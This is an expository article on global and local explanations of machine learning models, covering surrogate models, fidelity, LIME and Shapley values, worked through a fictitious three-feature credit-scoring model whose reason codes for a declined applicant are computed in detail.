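# Global and local explanations of machine learning models, and reason codes for individual decisions

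## What it means to explain a model, with a small credit model as the example

A predictive model is a function that takes a record about a person or a thing and returns a number. Lenders use such models to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, and hospitals and courts use them for other forecasts. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, and the field of explainable AI has produced many methods for describing how they behave. A global explanation describes a model over the whole range of inputs on which people use it. A local explanation covers one prediction, or the model's behaviour near one input. Lenders in the United States turn local explanations into reason codes, which are short standard statements of what counted against a refused applicant.

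*Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) tabulates published definitions of "interpretability" and "explainability", and they conflict. One author treats the two words as synonyms, another keeps "explanation" mostly for single predictions, and a third uses it to mean a second model that imitates the first. Calling a model "explainable" therefore tells people little unless they know which definition the speaker is using.

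### Scores, cutoffs and log odds

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, represent a model as a function f from an input space with d features to the real numbers. They assume nothing about the model's internal structure, so f may be a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a short formula. The number f(x) is the score of the record x.

A lender turns a score into a decision by choosing a cutoff and declining applicants on the wrong side of it. According to *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter in the FDIC's manual for US bank examiners, banks set their cutoffs to suit their own appetite for risk. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) likewise finds no universal threshold for acceptable risk. The same person with the same score can therefore get a loan from one bank and a refusal from another, and explaining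 the model alone won't account for the difference.

Credit scores usually start out as log odds. If p is the probability of default, the odds of default are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log odds of s correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so log odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of default, and log odds of −3 mean a chance of about 4.7%. Logistic regression, which the Federal Reserve Board describes as the typical statistical model for predicting loan performance, sets the log odds equal to a weighted sum of the features. Developers then rescale the result to a range that is easier to read, such as the FICO score's 300 to 850, where higher scores mean safer borrowers. The example model keeps the raw log odds of default, so a higher score means a riskier borrower.

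### A credit model with three features

Suppose a lender has the answers to three yes/no questions about each applicant, and codes yes as 1 and no as 0:

- D: has the applicant missed a payment recently?
- U: does the applicant's card balance exceed 50% of the limit (high "utilisation")?
- Y: is the applicant's credit file less than four years old?

The score is

f = −3 + 1.5D + 1.0U + 0.5Y + 1.0·D·U

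and the lender declines anyone who scores above −0.9, which corresponds to a default probability of about 29%.

The weights are fictitious, but the features are ordinary. According to the Federal Reserve Board, general-purpose credit scores draw on five types of information, including payment history, indebtedness and length of credit history. Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, attributes about 35%, 30% and 15% of its score's predictive accuracy to these three, respectively. Among the example's applicants, 20% have D = 1, 40% have U = 1 and 30% have Y = 1. The example treats the three features as independent for simplicity, but real credit characteristics tend to be correlated, which is one reason a typical scoring model includes only eight to fifteen of them.

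| D | U | Y | Share of applicants | Score f | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.6% | −3.0 | 4.7% | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 14.4% | −2.5 | 7.6% | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 22.4% | −2.0 | 11.9% | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.6% | −1.5 | 18.2% | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.4% | −1.5 | 18.2% | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.6% | −1.0 | 26.9% | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.6% | 0.5 | 62.2% | decline |
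| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4% | 1.0 | 73.1% | decline |

Only the last two rows have scores above the cutoff. They cover the 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of applicants who have both a recent missed payment and high utilisation. A feature can affect the score without changing any decision. For example, a young credit file adds 0.5 to any score but never moves an applicant across the cutoff. It comes closest in the row D = 1, U = 0, Y = 1, where the score of −1.0 is just below the cutoff.

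Applicant A is one of the 8%, with a recent missed payment (D = 1), a card balance above half the limit (U = 1), and a credit file at least four years old (Y = 0). A's score is −3 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 0 + 1.0 = 0.5, and the lender declines the application.

Without its last term the formula would be additive, meaning that each feature would add the same amount to the score whatever the values of the others. The term 1.0·D·U breaks this. A missed payment adds 1.5 to the score of someone with low utilisation and 2.5 to the score of someone with high utilisation; in the first case it multiplies the odds of default by about 4.5, in the second by about 12. Such a dependence is an interaction. It also creates a bookkeeping problem. In A's sum the 1.5 plainly belongs to D and the first 1.0 to U, but the final 1.0 belongs to the pair, and any method that hands out the whole score feature by feature has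 to divide it somehow. (Shapley values, which average over every order in which one could introduce the features, are the best-known rule for doing so.)

Molnar's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* (2025) lists the need to add interactions by hand as a limitation of the method. *Ideas on interpreting machine learning* (Hall, Ambati and Phan, 2017) points out that most machine learning algorithms pick them up automatically, often among many variables at once. Traditional credit scores have long included interactions by using separate point systems, called "scorecards", for different groups of people. The classic FICO score had ten in 2007. Where the weights differ between scorecards, the effect of one characteristic depends on whatever defines the group. One can rewrite the example model as two scorecards, −3 + 1.0U + 0.5Y for people without a recent missed payment and −1.5 + 2.0U + 0.5Y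 for people with one. Each scorecard is additive, but the full model is not, because the weight on U depends on whether the person has recently missed a payment.

Additivity also depends on the scale. Y has no interactions with other variables in the model, so it always multiplies the odds by e^0.5, about 1.65. But it raises the probability by 2.8 percentage points for someone with D = U = 0 and by 10.9 for someone with D = U = 1. An explanation in log odds can therefore look quite different from one in probabilities, even when both describe the same model correctly.

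### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The example model has five weights and eight possible inputs, so a person can read it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable when its form is constrained to be useful to people or consistent with what they know of the domain. For example, the designer may keep the model sparse or additive, or require the score to rise whenever a given feature rises. A black box is either a function too complicated for any human to understand or one that its owner keeps secret. By this definition, even the three-feature model would be a black box to Applicant A if the lender kept the formula secret.

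Some models fall between these extremes. Hall and colleagues sort functions by how hard they are to interpret, and the example is in the middle of their scale. It is not linear, since no single coefficient gives the effect of D, but it is monotonic, meaning that a yes never lowers the score. Hall and colleagues consider such functions often suitable for regulated uses because a lender can usually still generate reason codes from them. Functions that rise and then fall as a feature increases are harder to interpret. Larger models are also harder to read. Three yes/no questions give eight possible records and fifteen give 32,768, so nobody will read a full table for a model of ordinary size, though its individual weights may still be legible. Molnar's *Methods Overview* (2025) would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any.

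When nobody can read the model, an analyst can compute a post-hoc explanation, meaning one added after training. Many such methods need only the model's outputs. Molnar describes their shared procedure as sampling records, altering them, collecting the model's predictions for the altered records, and aggregating the results. The resulting explanation is an estimate with its own errors.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) measures those errors using a readable model that yields the exact overall importance of every feature. It runs two post-hoc methods on that model as if it were a black box, and compares their feature rankings with the exact one using Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME, which fits a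 simple model around each prediction, stayed near 0.63 at every sample size. LIME's ten strongest features overlapped with the exact ten at a Jaccard index of 0.45, or about six in common. KernelSHAP's error shrank with more samples, as sampling error should, but LIME's did not. A likely reason is that LIME measures something other than what the readable model reports as importance, a difference that more computing would not remove.

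### Global and local explanations, defined

Practitioners distinguish global from local interpretations by scope. According to Hall and colleagues, global interpretations describe the entire relationship that the model has learned, and they may be approximate or based on averages. Local interpretations describe small regions of it, such as a cluster of similar records. A small section of a complicated function is more likely to be linear or otherwise well behaved, so a local description can be more accurate than a global one. However, *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that most global measures of importance rest on established statistical results, while theoretical understanding of popular local methods, such as LIME and Shapley values, remains limited.

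Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, make the distinction exact. Their black box is a neural network that predicts which of two recipes a person will prefer, and their explanations are sets of logical rules, but the definitions are general. They start from a class of candidate models that people can read. An error measure L(T, f, A) records how badly a candidate T reproduces f on a region A of the input space, and a complexity measure Ω(T) counts, say, its rules or its non-zero weights. The candidate T is an approximation of f on A if

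L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε

where the infimum runs over all candidates T′. In words, T's error is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate can reach. T is an explanation of f on A if, in addition, Ω(T) ≤ κ for some fixed limit κ. Global and local explanations then differ only in the region. For a global explanation, A is the part of the input space that is relevant to the task. For a local explanation of an input x*, A is a ball around x*, meaning all inputs within a distance r of it.

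In the credit example, let the distance between two applicants be the number of answers on which they differ. The ball of radius 1 around Applicant A contains A's own record and the three that differ from it in one answer. The additive formula −4 + 2.5D + 2.0U + 0.5Y reproduces all four scores exactly, so it has no error as a local explanation at A. But it is off by one point for applicants with D = U = 0, who make up 48% of the total.

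The definition compares T with the best available candidate, so if every candidate is poor, the least poor one still qualifies. Fidelity, which is how closely the explanation's outputs match the model's, therefore needs a separate check. Fossemò and colleagues check it by comparing the rules' outputs with the network's over a sample of recipe pairs. The definition also leaves the choice of r to the analyst.

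*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) treats an explanation as a small set K of features that largely determines the decision, rather than as an imitation of the model. The local relevance of K for a person x is the probability that someone picked at random from those who share x's values on K gets the same decision as x. Global relevance is the average of this probability over all x. For Applicant A, the set {D} has a local relevance of only 0.4, since 40% of people with a missed payment also have high utilisation, and the lender approves the rest. Adding U raises the local relevance to 1. Globally, {D} alone reaches 0.904. The lender approves everyone without a missed payment, and among the other 20% two random people get the same decision with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.52. This is only slightly higher than the 0.853 that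 an empty set scores with no information about anyone. Approved applicants dominate the average, so it is least representative of declined applicants, who most want an explanation.

Attribution is narrower again. Sarpong and Commey define it as the splitting of a single prediction into contributions, one number per feature.

### Three questions about one refusal

Applicant A might want to know how the model works, why A's score is 0.5, and what makes people default. People often confuse these questions, partly because an answer to any of them can be called an "explanation".

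The formula is a complete explanation of how the model works. Changing A's record and recomputing the score partly explains A's own result. Setting U = 0 lowers the score to −1.5 and setting D = 0 lowers it to −2.0, and the lender would approve A in either case. Setting Y = 1 raises the score to 1.0. These results are facts about f, as certain as the formula. Molnar makes the same point about methods that only change an input and report the new prediction, and contrasts them with attributions, which are themselves a kind of model on top of the model. Determining how much of the 0.5 is due to the missed payment requires a rule for dividing the shared 1.0 and a choice of whom to compare A with.

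What makes people default is a question about the world, and f cannot settle it. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works and not to how the world works. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, show how far the two can come apart. They define the causal effect of a feature as the change in the average outcome when someone sets the feature to one value instead of another. For utilisation that would be

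E[default | do(U = 1)] − E[default | do(U = 0)]

where "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to merely observing people who happen to have high or low balances. They then generated small datasets with a known causal structure, trained a predictor on each, and computed the features' importance with a Shapley-based method. A feature that was a consequence of the outcome came out as important, although changing it would have left the outcome as it was. A genuine cause came out as unimportant, because its whole effect passed through another feature that was already among the predictor's inputs.

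Utilisation may well be such a case. The Federal Reserve Board observes that high utilisation can reflect a financial setback such as a loss of income. If lost income drives up both card balances and defaults, U will predict default whether or not it causes any. If a relative then pays off A's card, the score drops by 2.0 and the lender approves the loan, but A still has no job, and the risk of default may have hardly changed. In the corresponding test by Flaxman and colleagues, a feature that shared a common cause with the outcome received little importance, but the common cause was also an input to the predictor. The example model has no input for income, so U can stand in for it.

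Treating a model as an account of the world assumes that its structure reflects the world's. Molnar adds the further difficulty that several models often predict about equally well but have different interpretations. This is called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. A lender might find that a formula that uses the number of recent credit applications instead of utilisation is just as accurate. If the lender switched to that formula, Applicant A could get a different explanation for a refusal even though A's finances had not changed.

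## Global explanations: approximating the whole model with a simpler one

An analyst who cannot read a model can usually still run it on as many records as needed and fit a small, readable model, called a surrogate, to its scores. Because the surrogate is trained on these scores rather than on records of who actually defaulted, a good surrogate also reproduces the large model's mistakes.

### Fitting a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

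The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, which may be the training records, a separate sample of applicants or artificial records.
2. Run the model on each input and keep its score or decision.
3. Fit a readable model to these pairs. The usual choices are a shallow decision tree, a list of if-then rules, or an additive model.
4. Compare the outputs of the two models on fresh inputs that played no part in the fitting.

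The first three steps take only a few lines of code. In one example, *ReasonX* (2026) trains a neural network, collects its predicted labels, and fits a decision tree of depth three to them, so a reader can get the tree's prediction by answering at most three questions.

The fourth step yields the fidelity. For decisions, fidelity is simply the share of inputs on which the two models agree. For scores a common measure is R², which Visani (2023), in *Meaningful Insights*, a thesis written with the Italian credit bureau Crif, defines for surrogates as

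R² = 1 − Σ(g(x) − f(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

where g is the surrogate, f is the model and f̄ is the model's average score. A value of 1 means that the outputs are identical, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than giving everyone the average. The inputs have to be fresh because a flexible surrogate can match its own fitting sample almost perfectly. In the experiments of *SAILS* (2026), additive surrogates never had an R² below 0.999 on the data used to fit them, which is no evidence against overfitting.

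The third and fourth steps are in tension. Visani observes that a global tree is often either too simple to resemble the model or too complex to read. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, show that this trade-off eases as the surrogate covers less of the input space, which is the appeal of local surrogates such as LIME.

Some models don't need to be approximated. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to convert any random forest or boosted collection of trees into a single tree of minimal size with identical outputs. But the minimal tree may still be too big to read. Even the three-feature credit model needs a tree with eight leaves, one for every possible record, because changing any answer changes the score. Vidal and Schiffer also proved that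 checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given collection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In practice, most analysts accept an approximation and measure its fidelity on a sample.

### From TREPAN to credit scoring

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced an early version of the method, called TREPAN. An ordinary tree-building algorithm runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, since every split divides the remaining records. TREPAN gets around this by using the neural network as an oracle. It generates new records that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, labels them by running the network, and considers at least 1,000 records before choosing each split. It also grows the tree where doing so should help most, at the node n with the largest value of

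reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated agreement with the network on those inputs.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes and tested them on four datasets. The trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. On the heart disease data the agreement was 94.1%. The tree diagnosed 81.8% of those patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a conventional tree trained directly on the patient records. TREPAN needs only the network's answers, so it would work equally well on other kinds of model.

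Later work changed how the algorithm generates its inputs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, estimate the distribution of the real data and draw new records from it at every node. On all twelve problems in their comparison, their trees had higher fidelity than trees from CART, a standard algorithm. They argue that with a global explanation, data scientists don't have to validate predictions one at a time. They also say that a tree that approximates the model well enough "mirrors the computation" inside the model, which is a much stronger claim than saying the tree has high fidelity.

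In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used surrogates to audit risk scores, including those of the loan platform Lending Club. They fitted one transparent model to the scores and another to the outcomes, then compared the two. If a feature matters more in the first model than in the second, it may have more weight in the score than the outcomes justify. The method needs only records with their scores and outcomes, so an outside auditor can use it without running the lender's model.

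Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, describes how surrogates fit into credit work and treats a shallow tree as an approximate flow chart of the model. Hall assumes that features appearing high up and often in the tree are important in the model, and says that features directly above or below one another may interact. Hall first tried this on simulated data, where the outcome depended on four known features and eight others were noise, and the tree placed the four real features prominently. But there are few theoretical guarantees that a tree represents the model, so Hall recommends always reporting an error measure with it.

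Hall's credit example uses a public dataset of credit card customers and a boosted model, constrained so that each feature can push the predicted probability of default in only one direction. A depth-three surrogate tree had an average R² of 0.86 and a typical error of 0.08 in the predicted probability. The tree split first on the customer's most recent repayment status, which was also the most important feature by Shapley values. The highest predictions were for customers who were behind on their latest payment, had also been late four payments earlier, and had a fairly small bill in between. A model validator can ask whether this pattern makes sense. For a customer near a cutoff, though, an error of 0.08 could easily change the decision.

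### An additive surrogate for the credit model

The example model is f = −3 + 1.5D + 1.0U + 0.5Y + 1.0·D·U, and an additive surrogate has no room for the last term. Least squares spreads it over the others. Of the applicants with a missed payment, 40% also have high utilisation and get the extra point, so D picks up 0.4. Likewise U picks up 0.2, and the constant falls by 0.08 to keep the average right. The best additive surrogate for this population is therefore

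g = −3.08 + 1.9D + 1.2U + 0.5Y

The variance of the model's scores is 1.014 and the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.0384. The surrogate's R² is therefore 1 − 0.0384/1.014, or about 0.96, which would satisfy many analysts.

With the lender's cutoff of −0.9, an applicant with a missed payment, low utilisation and a young credit file (D = 1, U = 0, Y = 1) has a surrogate score of −3.08 + 1.9 + 0.5 = −0.68, which is above the cutoff and means a refusal. The model's score is −1.0, so the lender approves the loan. Such applicants are 3.6% of the total but 31% of the surrogate's refusals, because only 11.6% of all applicants are refused under the surrogate. Anyone who read the surrogate as a description of the lender's policy would wrongly conclude that a missed payment and a young file are enough for a refusal.

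The errors are very unevenly distributed:

| Group | Share of applicants | Model score minus surrogate score | Share of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0, U = 0 | 48% | +0.08 | 8% |
| D = 0, U = 1 | 32% | −0.12 | 12% |
| D = 1, U = 0 | 12% | −0.32 | 32% |
| D = 1, U = 1 | 8% | +0.48 | 48% |

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, states the general rule that the overall squared error is the average of the errors in each region, weighted by each region's share of the sample. The simpler model can easily imitate the original for the 80% of applicants without a missed payment, which lowers the average. All of the lender's refusals come from the other 20%, where the mean squared error is 16 times as high.

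R² also doesn't depend on the cutoff. The surrogate overstates the score by 0.32 for everyone with D = 1 and U = 0. This doesn't change the decision for those with an older file, whose score only rises from −1.5 to −1.18, but it moves those with a young file above the cutoff. By comparison, a depth-two tree can split on D and then U, and give each of the four resulting groups its average score. Its R² is slightly lower, at 0.95, because it ignores Y, but it reproduces all of the lender's decisions.

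The rate of agreement on decisions can also mislead, because the model approves most applicants. The additive surrogate agrees with the model on 96.4% of decisions, but a surrogate that approves everybody agrees on 92%. Burger therefore recommends a skill score, defined as one minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to that of an explicit reference predictor. If the reference is "approve everyone" and the error is the share of decisions that differ from the model's, the additive surrogate's skill is 1 − 3.6/8 = 0.55.

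Real models show the same unevenness. Burger trained a neural network on synthetic data, chose 50 points where its predicted probability was close to 50%, and fitted a surrogate around each. The mean squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhoods but 0.1094 close to the chosen points, and skill relative to a constant prediction fell from 0.742 to 0.258. These were local surrogates, but an average can hide a poor fit in a global surrogate in the same way. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts Californian house prices. Its R² was about 0.65 for districts in the middle of the income range but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), rules extracted from a language model that judges whether text is harmful agreed with that model on 98% of cases in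 one benchmark and 71% in another, so a single fidelity figure would mean little unless the benchmark were named.

### Whether the model uses what the surrogate uses

People read surrogates to learn what the model relies on. Fidelity measures only how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's, so even in a high-fidelity surrogate, a large weight on utilisation does not show that the model uses utilisation.

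Bastani and colleagues' claim that a close approximation mirrors the model's computation looks too strong given the results of Hemenway and Wolfe (2026). *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* examines transformers, a type of neural network, that grade school essays directly from the text. Hemenway and Wolfe described each essay by 61 measurements, such as average sentence length and the number of punctuation problems, and fitted random forests to predict the transformers' scores from these measurements. The forests reached an R² between 0.81 and 0.95 on held-out essays, although none of the measurements is an input to any transformer. Some are composites that the researchers built themselves, with names like "analytical sophistication". A transformer might compute something similar internally, or it might respond to other properties that good essays tend to share. Hemenway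 and Wolfe therefore do not treat the measurements as the transformers' decision process.

Correlated features cause the same trouble in credit data. Suppose the analyst's file lacks utilisation but records W, whether the applicant has recently applied for another card. W is yes for 40% of applicants, matches U for 95% of them, and is unrelated to D and Y. An additive surrogate built on D, W and Y then has an R² of 0.89 and gives W a weight of about 1.1, although the model has never received W as an input. If W matched U for everyone, the two surrogates would have identical fidelity, and the analyst could not tell them apart using any sample of real applicants. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this a failure of identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations answer the chosen questions equally well. Tan and colleagues devised a statistical test for whether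 a dataset lacks features that the model uses. They concluded that such features are probably missing from the public data on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending.

The surrogate also depends on the inputs used to fit it. If the features are independent, the additive surrogate's weight on D is 1.5 plus the share of the sample with high utilisation, and its weight on U is 1.0 plus the share with a missed payment. Among ordinary applicants, the weights are 1.9 for D and 1.2 for U. In a sample of troubled accounts where 80% had missed a payment and 20% had high utilisation, they would be 1.7 and 1.8, so U would rank first even though the model is the same.

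Artificial inputs may also not resemble any real person. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its own distribution, subject to the conditions on the path through the tree, and so ignores most correlations. Burger generated records around real people in US census data. Whether or not the generator preserved correlations, about 73% of the records were physically impossible, for example because of a negative capital gain. A surrogate fitted to such records partly describes how the model treats people who cannot exist. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, used a genetic algorithm to search for rule sets that imitate medical neural networks. When they replaced the real inputs with random ones from the same ranges, the rules became less accurate on real patients in most of their tests. They suspect that the rules had copied the networks' erratic behaviour where real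 data are sparse.

Even with a fixed sampling method, a second sample can produce a different tree. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warn that a surrogate tree may reflect the particular sample more than the model. They test at each split whether a new sample would lead to the same choice, and generate more data until that is very likely. This can take an enormous number of records when two splits are almost equally good. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one diabetes model and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of corresponding nodes matched with 2,000 samples per node, and 67% with 20,000.

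Kodavanti and colleagues' results also include rule sets that matched a network equally well but differed greatly in content. On one split of a breast cancer dataset, the network classified essentially all the test cases within its training range correctly, so a rule set's accuracy on those cases is also its agreement with the network. Rule sets evolved for accuracy alone scored 94.7% with an average of 39 conditions, and those evolved to be short as well had the same score with an average of 1.5. A doctor who read one of each would form different ideas of which inputs the network uses. Outside the training range, the network was right in 76% of cases and the longer rule sets in 91%. The rules predicted better there, but they must have disagreed with the network in at least 15% of cases, which makes them poor descriptions of it.

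It is also unsafe to infer that the model ignores a feature because the surrogate omits it. The depth-two tree for the credit model does not split on the age of the credit file, but in the model a young file raises any applicant's score by half a point.

A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs and still predict the actual outcome much less accurately than the model does. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, with an R² of 0.87 against the true costs. A linear surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92, but predicted the true costs with an R² of only 0.67. An ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. The network's advantage over a linear model was in the small part of its outputs that the surrogate missed.

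An analyst with access to the model can test the inference directly by changing only that feature. If the score changes, the model uses the feature, at least for that record. The analyst can also check individual rules. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats a rule as a statement about a network that either holds for all inputs or fails for some. For the credit model, "no missed payment means approval" holds for every applicant, but "a missed payment means refusal" fails for the 12% with low utilisation. A rule that passes this check is true of the model even if the rule set it came from has low fidelity. These checks are especially important because someone can deliberately choose a misleading surrogate.

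### Reporting fidelity by region and near the cutoff

A defender of surrogates can reply that most of these failures come from relying on a single average. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) acknowledges that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes, and recommends flagging the regions where it is unreliable. *φ-Table* (2025) pairs the surrogate's fidelity with the stability of its coefficients when the analyst resamples the data. Both take little extra work, and in the credit example regional figures expose the problem. The 3.6% of applicants with D = 1, U = 0 and Y = 1 are the only ones with a model score within half a point of the cutoff, and the surrogate's decision differs from the model's for all of them. For the 21.6% of applicants within a full point of the cutoff, agreement is 83%.

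This is a good reply, but it depends on choosing informative regions and the right measure of error. If the analyst split applicants by the age of their credit file, the mean squared error would be 0.0384 in both groups, so the split would reveal no difference. Counting wrong decisions instead would show none among older files and a 12% error rate among young ones. The cutoff is an obvious place to look because its position is known in advance, but an interaction among several of fifteen features is much harder to find.

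Regional figures also show only where a surrogate fails, so the analyst still has to find out what the model does there. Here the fix is easy, because adding the term D·U to the surrogate reproduces the model exactly. For larger models, Jia, Singh and colleagues extract the most frequent interactions from a large pretrained model and add them to an additive one (*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, 2026). They then fit the additive model to the original data, so it is no longer a surrogate but could replace the large model.

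Even a good surrogate may be too coarse to explain a single applicant's score. The surrogate gives Applicant A a score of 0.02, while the model gives 0.5, so the surrogate's weights cannot account for A's actual score. Hall's credit example uses the surrogate tree only for an overview. For an individual customer, the reason codes, such as a latest payment two months overdue, come from Shapley values that Hall computed from the boosted model itself.

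## Local explanations: dividing one prediction among its features

LIME explains Applicant A's score of 0.5 by fitting a simple model to the scores of records that resemble A's. Shapley values split the gap between A's score and the average score into one part for each of A's three features. Both methods give one number per feature, but the numbers differ even when both computations are exact.

### LIME

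Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain the prediction for a record x, LIME takes four steps:

1. Create many altered copies of x.
2. Run the model on each copy and keep its score.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to x.
4. Fit a sparse linear model to the weighted scores and report its coefficients.

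The explanation is the candidate model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy in the form that the model accepts, and z′ is a simpler description of it for the reader, usually a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of x the copy keeps. For a text, z′ records which words remain. Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to forbid more than K non-zero coefficients. In practice they choose the K features with Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then compute the coefficients by least squares. The weight of a copy is

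π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D(x, z) is its distance from x and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes all but the nearest copies nearly irrelevant.

LIME is fast enough to run on a laptop, where Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds. They also show that LIME can reveal problems that a model's accuracy does not. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of unseen posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

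For Applicant A, suppose LIME draws its copies from the applicant population and takes the squared distance to be the number of answers that differ from A's. With enough copies, LIME's coefficients are the weights of an additive surrogate fitted to a sample in which records close to A's count for more. Those on D and U therefore change with the kernel width:

| Kernel width σ | D | U | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
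| close to 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.47 | 1.93 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| very large | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.50 |

With a very large width, every copy has the same weight and LIME returns the global additive surrogate. With a very small width, it returns the effects of changing A's answers one at a time. LIME software usually codes a feature by whether the copy matches x, which would make Y's coefficient −0.5 because A's file is not young. If K were 2, LIME would drop Y and report only the first two columns.

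All of these rows are valid, but someone has to choose σ, and the objective provides no rule for doing so. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the default width in the LIME software depends on the number of features. *Regional Explanations* describes such choices as heuristics that become harder to tune as the number of features grows. The choice can matter more than it does in the credit example. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that a coefficient can become zero at certain widths.

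LIME's default procedure for numerical data cuts each variable into four bins and reports the effect of falling in the same bin as x. Two people in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, however different their exact values, and a small change that takes someone across a boundary can change the explanation completely. In their analysis of this procedure, Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's own, and that LIME ignores features the model does not use, apart from sampling noise. They also found misleading artefacts for models built from decision trees.

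LIME's linear model also may not reproduce the score it explains. At σ = 1 it gives A a score of 0.29 instead of 0.5, because a linear model cannot represent the interaction between D and U. Shapley values are defined so that their sum, plus a baseline, equals the score.

### Shapley values for Applicant A

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a group's joint earnings among its players. When the method is used to explain a prediction, the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between one person's score and the average score. In the credit example, Applicant A's score is 0.5 and the average is −2.07, so the gap is 0.5 − (−2.07) = 2.57.

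The calculation needs a value function v(S), which gives the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. Here v(S) is the average score of applicants who share A's answers on S:

| Known answers | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | −2.07 |
| D = 1 | −0.55 |
| U = 1 | −1.35 |
| Y = 0 | −2.22 |
| D = 1, U = 1 | 0.65 |
| D = 1, Y = 0 | −0.70 |
| U = 1, Y = 0 | −1.50 |
| all three | 0.50 |

The Shapley value of feature i, with d features in all, is

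φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the difference that learning i makes to someone who already knows S. The first is the probability that, when the features arrive in random order, exactly the members of S come before i. So φ_i is the average difference that i makes over all possible orders.

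Adding D raises the expected score by 1.52 if D comes before U (for example, from −2.07 to −0.55) and by 2.00 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the six orders, so D's Shapley value is the average, 1.76. U adds 0.72 if it comes before D and 1.20 if it comes after, which averages to 0.96. Y always contributes −0.15, because 30% of applicants have a young file and A does not. The three values sum to 2.57.

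The interaction takes a little more care. One can write A's gap as

2.57 = 1.52 + 0.72 − 0.15 + 0.48

where the first three numbers are what D, U and Y contribute alone, and the 0.48 appears only once both D and U are known. Game theorists call these parts Harsanyi dividends. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) explain in *Beyond Shapley Values* that the Shapley rule is equivalent to sharing each dividend equally among the features that produce it. D and U therefore get 0.24 each on top of their own contributions.

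D and U still get unequal shares of the model's extra point. The average score already includes 0.08 of it, since 8% of applicants have D = U = 1. Of the remaining 0.92, D gets 0.56 and U gets 0.36. D gets more because a missed payment is rarer than high utilisation, so knowing only that D = 1 raises the expected value of D·U from 0.08 to 0.4, while knowing only that U = 1 raises it to 0.2.

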